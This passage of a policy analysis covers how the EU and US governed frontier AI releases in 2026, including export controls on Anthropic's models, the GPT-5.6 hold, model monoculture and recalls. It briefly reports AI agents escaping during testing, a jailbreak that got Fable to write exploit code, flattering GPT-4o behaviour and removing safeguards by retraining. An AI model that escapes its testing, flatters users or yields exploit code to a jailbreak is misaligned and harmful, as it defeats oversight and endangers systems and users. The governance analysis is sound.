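The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act covers the incidents. Lawyers have objected that the incidents happened during testing, which the Act excludes if it takes place before a model's release. The Commission's likely answer, according to Bloomberg's sources, is that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That answer is easier to defend if the developer later released the model, because the developer then had a duty to assess the model's risks, and an escape during testing is evidence about those risks.

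The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but an accidental escape fits that term poorly, even though the agents reached real companies. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. There would be a better argument against applying the exclusion if any of the models was already on the EU market when its developer tested it, because the exclusion covers only testing before release. Whether it applies may therefore depend largely on which models escaped and when each company released them.

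Timing could cause another problem for the Commission. The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine them only on August 2, 2026, after both companies had disclosed the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Commission cannot punish earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that their safeguards were still inadequate after that date.

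## United States: voluntary review backed by export controls

American officials have delayed one frontier model and forced two others offline, though they have no filing system like China's or recall power like the EU's. They asked developers to submit models for voluntary review and used export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad, against a developer that had already released its models. Developers can legally decline the review, but violating an export control can lead to criminal penalties.

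### From Mythos Preview to an executive order

Anthropic itself imposed the first restriction in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and gave it to selected partners instead of the public, according to The Information. The Center for American Progress traces Executive Order 14409 to that announcement. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes ten weeks of work with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies while they developed the approach behind the order. The post is dated June 30, so this work would have begun around April 21, more than seven weeks before Commerce acted against the company.

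In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Anthropic and OpenAI already had testing agreements. The White House's draft order stalled for weeks because of political infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the testing should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

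The order Trump signed on June 2 made every step optional for developers, though some officials had wanted something stricter. Ten days later, the Commerce Department partly offset their loss by imposing a binding requirement under a different law.

### What Executive Order 14409 allows

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for developers of covered models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark, after consulting other officials, to decide which models are covered. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model scored. A model that was poor at hacking would not be covered, even if it could help design a pathogen.

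A participating developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Press reports such as *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) often count the 30 days back from public release instead. If the developer of the fictional Heron plans to release it to banks and power companies on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the order would let officials start testing on August 2, 60 days before the public launch, rather than on September 1, as the common misreading implies.

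When the 30 days end, the developer can release the model even if officials have found something alarming or have not finished their review, because the order does not call for them to pass or fail it. Permitland's office could at least refuse a model that it had finished reviewing. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

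Developers can also "collaborate" with the government to select the trusted partners. The order does not specify who decides if they disagree, so officials have no formal veto over the list.

The clause disclaiming any licensing requirement applies only to Section 3. It begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize", so officials cannot cite Section 3 as their authority for a mandatory licence, but the clause does not stop them from requiring one under another law. The order itself gives nobody the power to stop a release, but Section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers, including any that Congress has granted them to block one. Section 5 also rules out any right that a developer could enforce in court, so a company that thought officials had turned the review into a licence could not sue them for breaking the order.

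### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 9 to July 1

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. It released Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic, the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

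Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg story, quotes from a copy. Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The law firm Spencer Fane estimates in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

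Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 9 | Open to the public | Open to selected partners |
| June 12 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
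| June 26 | Still off | Commerce clears certain trusted partners |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Open to the public again | Back for a set of US organisations, with more to follow |

Anthropic's staff held virtual meetings with officials and went to the Commerce Department on June 15. Three days later, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, who could restore access and by what criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Developers had no public document that answered these questions.

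*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on June 26 that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The first model officials readmitted was therefore the one with fewer safeguards. This order makes sense if they worried mainly about who was using the models, because they could vet a short list of partners but not the public.

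During the same two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable with the government's help. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique behind the dispute more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on June 30, 18 days after imposing it, and the models came back the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

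### What is on record about the government's reasons

The letters, dates and restoration are well documented, but the government's reasons are much less so because it has never published the evidence behind the order.

Anthropic says officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. The tests also don't settle whether even a narrow jailbreak could justify the withdrawal.

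Anthropic's first statement, on June 12, described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known, and did not mention the exploit code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary of public reports, describes a more serious concern, that the bypass gave access to Fable's unrestricted abilities, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits. Anthropic did not yet have detailed written evidence from the government on June 12, which may explain why its first account was less complete than its second.

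The fullest official explanation came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), testified to a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He also said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI might hold that view and still have found the jailbreak worrying. Neither Kessler's reported testimony nor Anthropic's account shows whether CAISI recommended the order.

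Another explanation is that officials feared a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the bypass. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that this claim rests on anonymous sources. The claim is unconfirmed, though it would fit the legal ground Lutnick cited, which concerns foreign military intelligence.

The two sides also describe the settlement differently. The Next Web reports that Commerce lifted the controls in exchange for promises to detect security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. Anthropic presents its promises as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals. Its promises include earlier government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Either way, Anthropic left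 the dispute with more obligations to the government than it had before.

### How access to a model can count as an export

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations and can use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters to American chip firms about particular customers in China. The company need not have broken any rule, and a competitor with a similar product can keep exporting as before unless it gets its own letter.

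Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One, a regulation, allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for the military-intelligence risk, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for extending the requirement to every foreigner.

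Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a Canadian colleague on a temporary work visa, that counts as an export to Canada. Showing it to a lawful permanent resident of the United States is not an export, because the regulations do not count permanent residents as foreign persons.

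Whether export controls apply to users of a hosted model depends on whether access "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it also did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. A bill before Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

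The government's best reply involves distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can extract some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing it. In response, the essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the deemed export rule excludes finished programs. The essay also considers law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology if they help someone develop a controlled item. That theory would avoid the problem of release, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention individual answers.

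The legal case for requiring a licence therefore looks weak for ordinary users and much stronger for foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Yet the June 26 letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, while Fable's users remained cut off.

The procedure is also disputed. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler later told the committee that "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications require. That explains why he thought interagency review was unnecessary, but it does not address the public notice process.

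No court ruled on any of this before Lutnick withdrew the order. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, but the withdrawal a week later removed much of the reason for a ruling. Commerce's legal power over access to hosted models is therefore still doubtful, even though its order was enough to take two models offline in an evening.

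The letter and the executive order differ in every part of a power over release:

| Part | Review under Executive Order 14409 | Export-control letter to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | An official finding of unacceptable military-intelligence risk |
| Evidence | The model, if the developer offers it | The government's own assessment, which it has not published |
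| Decider | The NSA director, who decides only whether a model is covered | The commerce secretary |
| Default on silence | The developer may release the model | Foreigners have no access without a licence |
| Remedy | None | Criminal and civil penalties |
| Review | No enforceable rights | A licence application or a lawsuit |

Kessler linked the voluntary review to export controls when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global, he replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a developer's models if it doesn't follow the order's pathway, and that companies now know this. Because Kessler heads the agency that administers export controls, his reply is the clearest evidence that the voluntary review has a sanction behind it. Cooperation isn't guaranteed to protect a developer from restrictions, since Anthropic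 had let the government test Fable before the launch.

Export controls restrict foreign access, though, and they stopped Americans from using Fable only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A developer that verified nationality could keep serving Americans at home while it applied for a licence. The controls would then do much less to stop a domestic release, although they could still disrupt the developer's work if many of its researchers were foreign.

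### The hold on GPT-5.6

Without a legal order, the White House's offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios describes the request as the first of its kind to an American AI company before a release. Lutnick also discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on June 24. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

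The same source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results partly support this comparison. The model's flagship version, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. But in OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete one by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk.

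According to Axios, OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain why the talks began. It may help explain why OpenAI later accepted a limited launch.

Accounts differ on who chose the first users. OpenAI said in its announcement only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI sent officials a list of partners and the officials cleared each one. In that case, officials had a veto over partners, which the executive order does not give them.

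OpenAI complied but objected to making the arrangement a "long-term default". It argued that this would keep the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems against attack. A hold meant to prevent hacking can also delay the repair of the flaws that hackers exploit. The harm from this delay depends on how many defenders are early partners, and about 20 organisations is a small share of those with systems to protect.

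CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI announced the same night that it would release the model on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected the source's description in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

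A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The two statements may be legally consistent. Fable was under a licence requirement that only Commerce could lift, whereas no legal order covered GPT-5.6, and OpenAI could lawfully have launched it to everyone on June 26. But the denial is hard to accept as a description of events. If the companies alone decided the scope of releases, officials would have had no reason to clear OpenAI's customers one by one.

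### The framework that the White House did not publish

The executive order called for a repeatable process by August 1. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House announced the framework was ready but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On August 4 officials reviewed it in a closed meeting with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. 高 reports that only the companies at the meeting learned the details, and that some attendees were still discussing whether finishing the framework would take another session.

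*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports one leaked provision, which would exempt open-weight models from the framework, according to three people familiar with it. Officials may have seen less need to test open models because they were less capable than the best American closed ones. However, the exemption would exclude from review the only models that no one can recall after release.

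CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Critics say the secrecy could let officials favour some companies over others. It also makes the framework's effect on releases hard to judge.

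The framework cannot lawfully create a licence based on the executive order, because the order disclaims that authority. It could still describe when officials will ask for a delay and how long they expect it to last. 高 reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's CSET, calls the result a "soft compliance" system. She argues that a developer has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. That seems right for a developer of closed models that takes Kessler's warning seriously, although the framework gives nobody the formal power to stop a release.

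### The September Accord and the audit deadlines

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, but the White House's later statement names SpaceX in place of xAI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the Accord as a four-point plan for self-regulation, built around independent audits and internal controls. The companies made a moral commitment and accepted no legal penalty for breaking it.

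The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026) sets out the timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a schedule for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

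The controls are meant partly to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This aim goes beyond the executive order's concern with people misusing models for hacking, since it also covers models that break into systems without being asked to.

Neither the Accord nor the timetable gives the government or an auditor the power to stop a release. An auditor might find a fault that persuades a company's board to delay a model, but the board already had the power to delay it. The companies have also set no deadline for the audits. A company could hire its auditor on December 31 and release a new model the following week, before the auditor had examined it.

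## How fast a model spreads, and what a recall can still reach

In the United States and the European Union, most frontier models reach the public before any authority has decided whether they should. If a model has a serious fault, the damage depends on how many decision-making processes already use it when someone notices the fault, and on how much a recall can still stop.

### How one model enters many decision chains

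When a developer replaces a hosted model, customers' next requests go to the new one, and nobody has to install anything. Some developers let business customers stay on a fixed version for a while before retiring it.

Many of these customers are software companies. A firm that sells a tool for sorting insurance claims may send every claim to a frontier model through a programming interface, which lets one program call another. The insurers that buy the tool then depend on the model too, perhaps without knowing which one it is. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software, can also act on a model's output before anyone has read it, for example by placing an order or changing a program.

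Consumer agents can spread quickly. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States and Canada on September 8, 2026, and more than 10 million people had set it up by October 21, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Muse can browse the web, send emails and book travel. People use it mostly for shopping, and the average purchase is over $200.

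Muse has ten million accounts, but Meta says only a quarter of the people who set it up use it daily. A fault in the model behind Muse could therefore affect about 2.5 million people in a day. Internal data from a few weeks after the launch showed just over 3 million people giving it at least one instruction a week, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Meta is also working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let customers' agents deal directly with businesses' agents, so a single purchase could depend on two models.

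Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of American businesses used it, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October the share had risen to 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's chart of the same survey. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) shows a much higher rate, 40.7%, among firms with 250 or more employees.

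Other estimates are much higher. A comparison by the Federal Reserve (2026) lists 18% from a survey that counts every firm equally and 78% from one that weights firms by their number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* applies both methods to the same Census data and gets 18% and 32%, so weighting explains only part of the gap. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, argues against averaging such figures because they cover different populations and define adoption differently.

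Use is often shallow, too. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of adopting firms use AI in three or fewer business functions. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms use AI, but the executives themselves use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

More large companies are expanding their use of agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion were doing so, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 56% of respondents whose organisations run autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems without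 human review, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect a different set of respondents, but it also suggests that firms can decide to restore human review.

The number of firms using AI is growing slowly, but this does little to slow the spread of a new model. When a developer updates a hosted service, its existing customers move to the new model, along with all the chains they have built over several years.

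### When many institutions make the same mistake

Wide use of a model is more dangerous when its users all make the same mistakes. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of sound applicants, independently of one another. An applicant rejected by one lender can try the next, and all ten would reject only one sound applicant in ten billion. If the ten lenders use the same model in the same way, they all reject the same 10%, even though each lender is as accurate as before.

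Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can make decisions worse even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms. The firms then take turns, in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

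If both firms use the algorithm and it has overlooked a good candidate, the firm that hires second takes the next name on the same faulty list. Its own ranking would have given it another chance to spot that person. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm that each firm does best to adopt, whatever the other does, even though both end up worse off than if they had kept their own rankings. The problem disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, because a nearly perfect list serves both firms well. Firms can also avoid much of the loss by not all pursuing the top-scoring candidates, according to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025).

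Decision-makers may also share only part of a system. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measured how often every model in a group failed the same person, relative to chance. Models trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although both groups were about equally accurate. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In the image tests, models adapted from a shared foundation model had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch, and adjusting all of the shared model's parameters reduced the overlap further.

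Products built on the same frontier model will therefore not necessarily fail together. But Bommasani and colleagues tested much smaller models than today's. Many companies also now send instructions to a hosted model without changing its parameters, which probably leaves more of the shared model's faults in place.

Buying from different AI companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

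Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, although some may have been a poor fit for the job. In a separate simulation, firms that all used the same model were less likely to hire the best applicants, but the applicants they hired had more offers to choose from and so got jobs they liked better.

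Measuring how much of this agreement is excessive is harder. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Part of that correlation comes from the method, because each outcome moves all the forecasters' errors in the same direction. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the amount of monoculture one finds depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one chooses. Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even independent models would tend to share them.

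The consequences of agreement also depend on whether the models have good information. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied language models as traders in a simulated market. They separated each trader's response to a wrong price from the rest of its behaviour. If N traders' remaining behaviour has variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average is:

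(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. In a test of seven models, the second term was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model, so even an unlimited number of traders would remove only about half of the noise. The more capable models behaved more alike.

With accurate information, language-model traders kept the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did. Ross and colleagues then gave every trader eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The test was harsh because every trader read the same false comments and no other commentary contradicted them. A real market would usually have some dissent, but a convincing false report could reach many AI traders at once.

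Deliberate attacks are a further risk. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical work with illustrative numbers, a rational attacker will target a shared model once enough financial firms depend on it. Companies may also be less diversified than they think. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that using several vendors does not protect an insurer from a model's errors if they all build on that model.

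### The CrowdStrike update

These studies rely on theory, tests and simulations, but ordinary software has already failed in this way. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. The company's software runs deep inside the operating system, and computers that loaded the update crashed and could not restart normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the update had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft.

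That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included many at airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, an insurer, estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike's withdrawal of the update protected computers that had not yet loaded it but did not repair those that had crashed. Technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete the faulty file. The company reported that about 99% of its software on customers' Windows computers was running again by July 29, ten days after the withdrawal.

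CrowdStrike had checked the update before release, but a bug in its checking software let the fault through. It then sent the update to customers without first trying it on a small group. A trial would have exposed the crashes within minutes. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for such updates.

A hosted AI model would be easier to repair, because the developer could change it without touching customers' computers. But its faults could be harder to notice than a computer crash, because a model that misjudges loan applicants or writes insecure code can seem to work normally for weeks.

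### What an early discovery is worth

A simple calculation shows how much those weeks can matter. Suppose a model starts in 10,000 decision chains and doubles its reach every 10 days, so that on day t it is in 10,000 × 2^(t/10) chains. One chain using the model for one day counts as one chain-day of exposure. If somebody finds a flaw on day T, the total exposure up to then is about:

144,270 × (2^(T/10) − 1) chain-days

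A flaw found on day 40 has had about 2.16 million chain-days of exposure, fifteen times as many as one found on day 10 (about 144,000).

Steady doubling fits a new product that gains customers gradually, but a developer could instead switch 160,000 existing chains to the model on the first day. A flaw found on day 10 would already have had 1.6 million chain-days of exposure.

Suppose that one model in 20 has a flaw that users would find only on day 40, and that a review before release catches half of these flaws. Review then prevents 2.16 million chain-days of flawed use in one model out of 40, or an average of about 54,000 per model reviewed. The catch rate is an assumption, and real reviews may not reach it.

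Review also delays the other models, most of which have no such flaw. If review takes 30 days, a model that would have had 2.16 million chain-days of use by day 40 has had only 144,000, a loss of about 2.02 million. Customers can keep using the old model in the meantime, so each day they lose the difference between the two models.

Dividing 2.02 million by 54,000 gives about 37. On these assumptions, review is worth the delay only if a day of flawed use does at least 37 times as much harm as a day with the new model does good. The table changes one assumption at a time:

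| Assumption | Flawed chain-days prevented per model reviewed | Chain-days of use lost by day 40 | Harm needed to justify the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example, 30-day review | 54,000 | 2.02 million | 37 times the benefit |
| Review takes 13 days, like the hold on GPT-5.6 | 54,000 | 1.37 million | 25 times |
| Review catches nine flaws in ten | 97,000 | 2.02 million | 21 times |
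| One model in 100 has the flaw | 11,000 | 2.02 million | 187 times |
| Users would find the flaw on day 10 | 3,600 | 2.02 million | 560 times |
| Use doubles every 20 days | 22,000 | 746,000 | 34 times |

The severity of a flaw matters more than any number in the table. A flaw that makes a shopping agent choose slightly worse flights is unlikely to cause harm 37 times the benefit of a better model, but one that lets thieves empty bank accounts could easily cause harm thousands of times the benefit. A review that looks only for severe flaws is therefore easier to justify than one that looks for everything.

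Fast spread adds little to the case for review. When use doubles every 20 days instead of every 10, review prevents less harm, but less is also lost by delaying release, so the harm needed to justify review hardly changes. That threshold depends much more on how soon flaws are found after release. If users would find a flaw by day 10 anyway, a 30-day review would prevent little harm.

The calculation treats each chain's harm as separate, so accounting for correlated failure strengthens the case for review. When one bank's systems fail, its customers can turn to another bank, but not if every bank's systems fail together. If the daily harm grows with the square of the number of chains affected, a flaw found on day 40 does 85 times as much damage as one found on day 10, instead of 15 times as much.

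The calculation also understates both the drawbacks and the benefits of review. It omits the use lost after day 40, when the delayed model is still behind, and it assumes that people stop using a flawed model on the day someone finds the flaw, which is close to true only for some models.

### What a recall can and cannot undo

A recall works best on a hosted model, because the developer can switch the model off, as Anthropic did within an evening in June 2026, or go back to an earlier version. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that the version released in April 2025 flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

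Restoring an older version of a model usually disrupts customers less than switching the model off, but it only helps if the older version lacks the flaw. Companies may also have adapted their products to the newer version's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that problems are hard to fix after deployment because fixes disrupt operations. When more companies depend on a model, a recall prevents more harm but also interrupts more work, so officials may hesitate most to recall the most widely used models.

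| How users get the model | Who can stop it | How quickly | What continues afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted service | The developer | Minutes to hours | The effects of earlier outputs |
| Another product that calls the hosted model | The developer | Minutes to hours | The same, plus disruption until the product maker finds a replacement |
| A copy inside another product | The product maker, if customers install its update | Days to years | Use in products that nobody updates |
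| Downloaded open weights | Only each person who has a copy | No time limit | Any use that the holders choose to continue |

Recalling a model doesn't reverse what it has already done. Applicants whom a lender wrongly rejected stay rejected until someone reopens their files, and insecure code stays in a product until someone rewrites it. If each chain in the example makes one decision a day, a flaw found on day 40 leaves 2.16 million decisions to check. Companies can check them only if they recorded which model version they used for each one.

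Copies inside other products take longer to fix. Suppose the model is in 160,000 chains on day 40, and the owners of one in ten never install the update. Over the next 100 days, those 16,000 chains add 1.6 million chain-days of flawed use, about three-quarters as many as had accumulated before anyone found the flaw.

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o, but it cannot take back gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. If all 160,000 chains in the example used downloaded weights and carried on after day 40, within two weeks there would have been more flawed use after the discovery than before it.

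Developers and hosting sites can still take down the download page, warn users and publish a corrected version. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a correction reaches only those who choose to adopt it. That may be enough for an accidental flaw, since a hospital that learns its model misreads doses has good reason to replace it. But a correction is useless against someone who wants the dangerous ability. They can also remove a model's safeguards with a small amount of extra training and share the result with people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

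A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can keep using it after a government or developer withdraws the hosted version, and can repair a fault without waiting for the developer. The size of frontier models also limits misuse somewhat, because running and modifying the largest ones takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

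Some protections can last after release. Tse and colleagues consider removing dangerous material from training data one of the most durable, because knowledge that a model never had is hard to restore. A user can still supply the missing information later, however. They also recommend releasing a model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework, did this with GLM-5.3. It gave the model first to vetted security partners, then to customers through a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, Z.AI could still have withdrawn the model.

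## The argument for a public decision before release

Z.AI decided for itself when GLM-5.3 was safe enough to publish. Supporters of a public threshold think a company should need agreement from someone outside it before releasing the most dangerous models. Some call a public decision unavoidable, meaning either that it is justified because nothing less would protect the public, or that governments will intervene anyway. If governments will intervene anyway, the only choice is whether they set the threshold in advance or improvise it in a crisis. A person can accept either claim without accepting the other.

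The argument that a threshold is justified has five premises:

1. Some frontier models can cause severe harm.
2. That harm can outrun correction after release.
3. Liability and later enforcement deter developers too little.
4. Review before release can find enough to matter.
5. The developer should not be the sole judge.

The conclusion is that such models should have to meet some public threshold before wide deployment.

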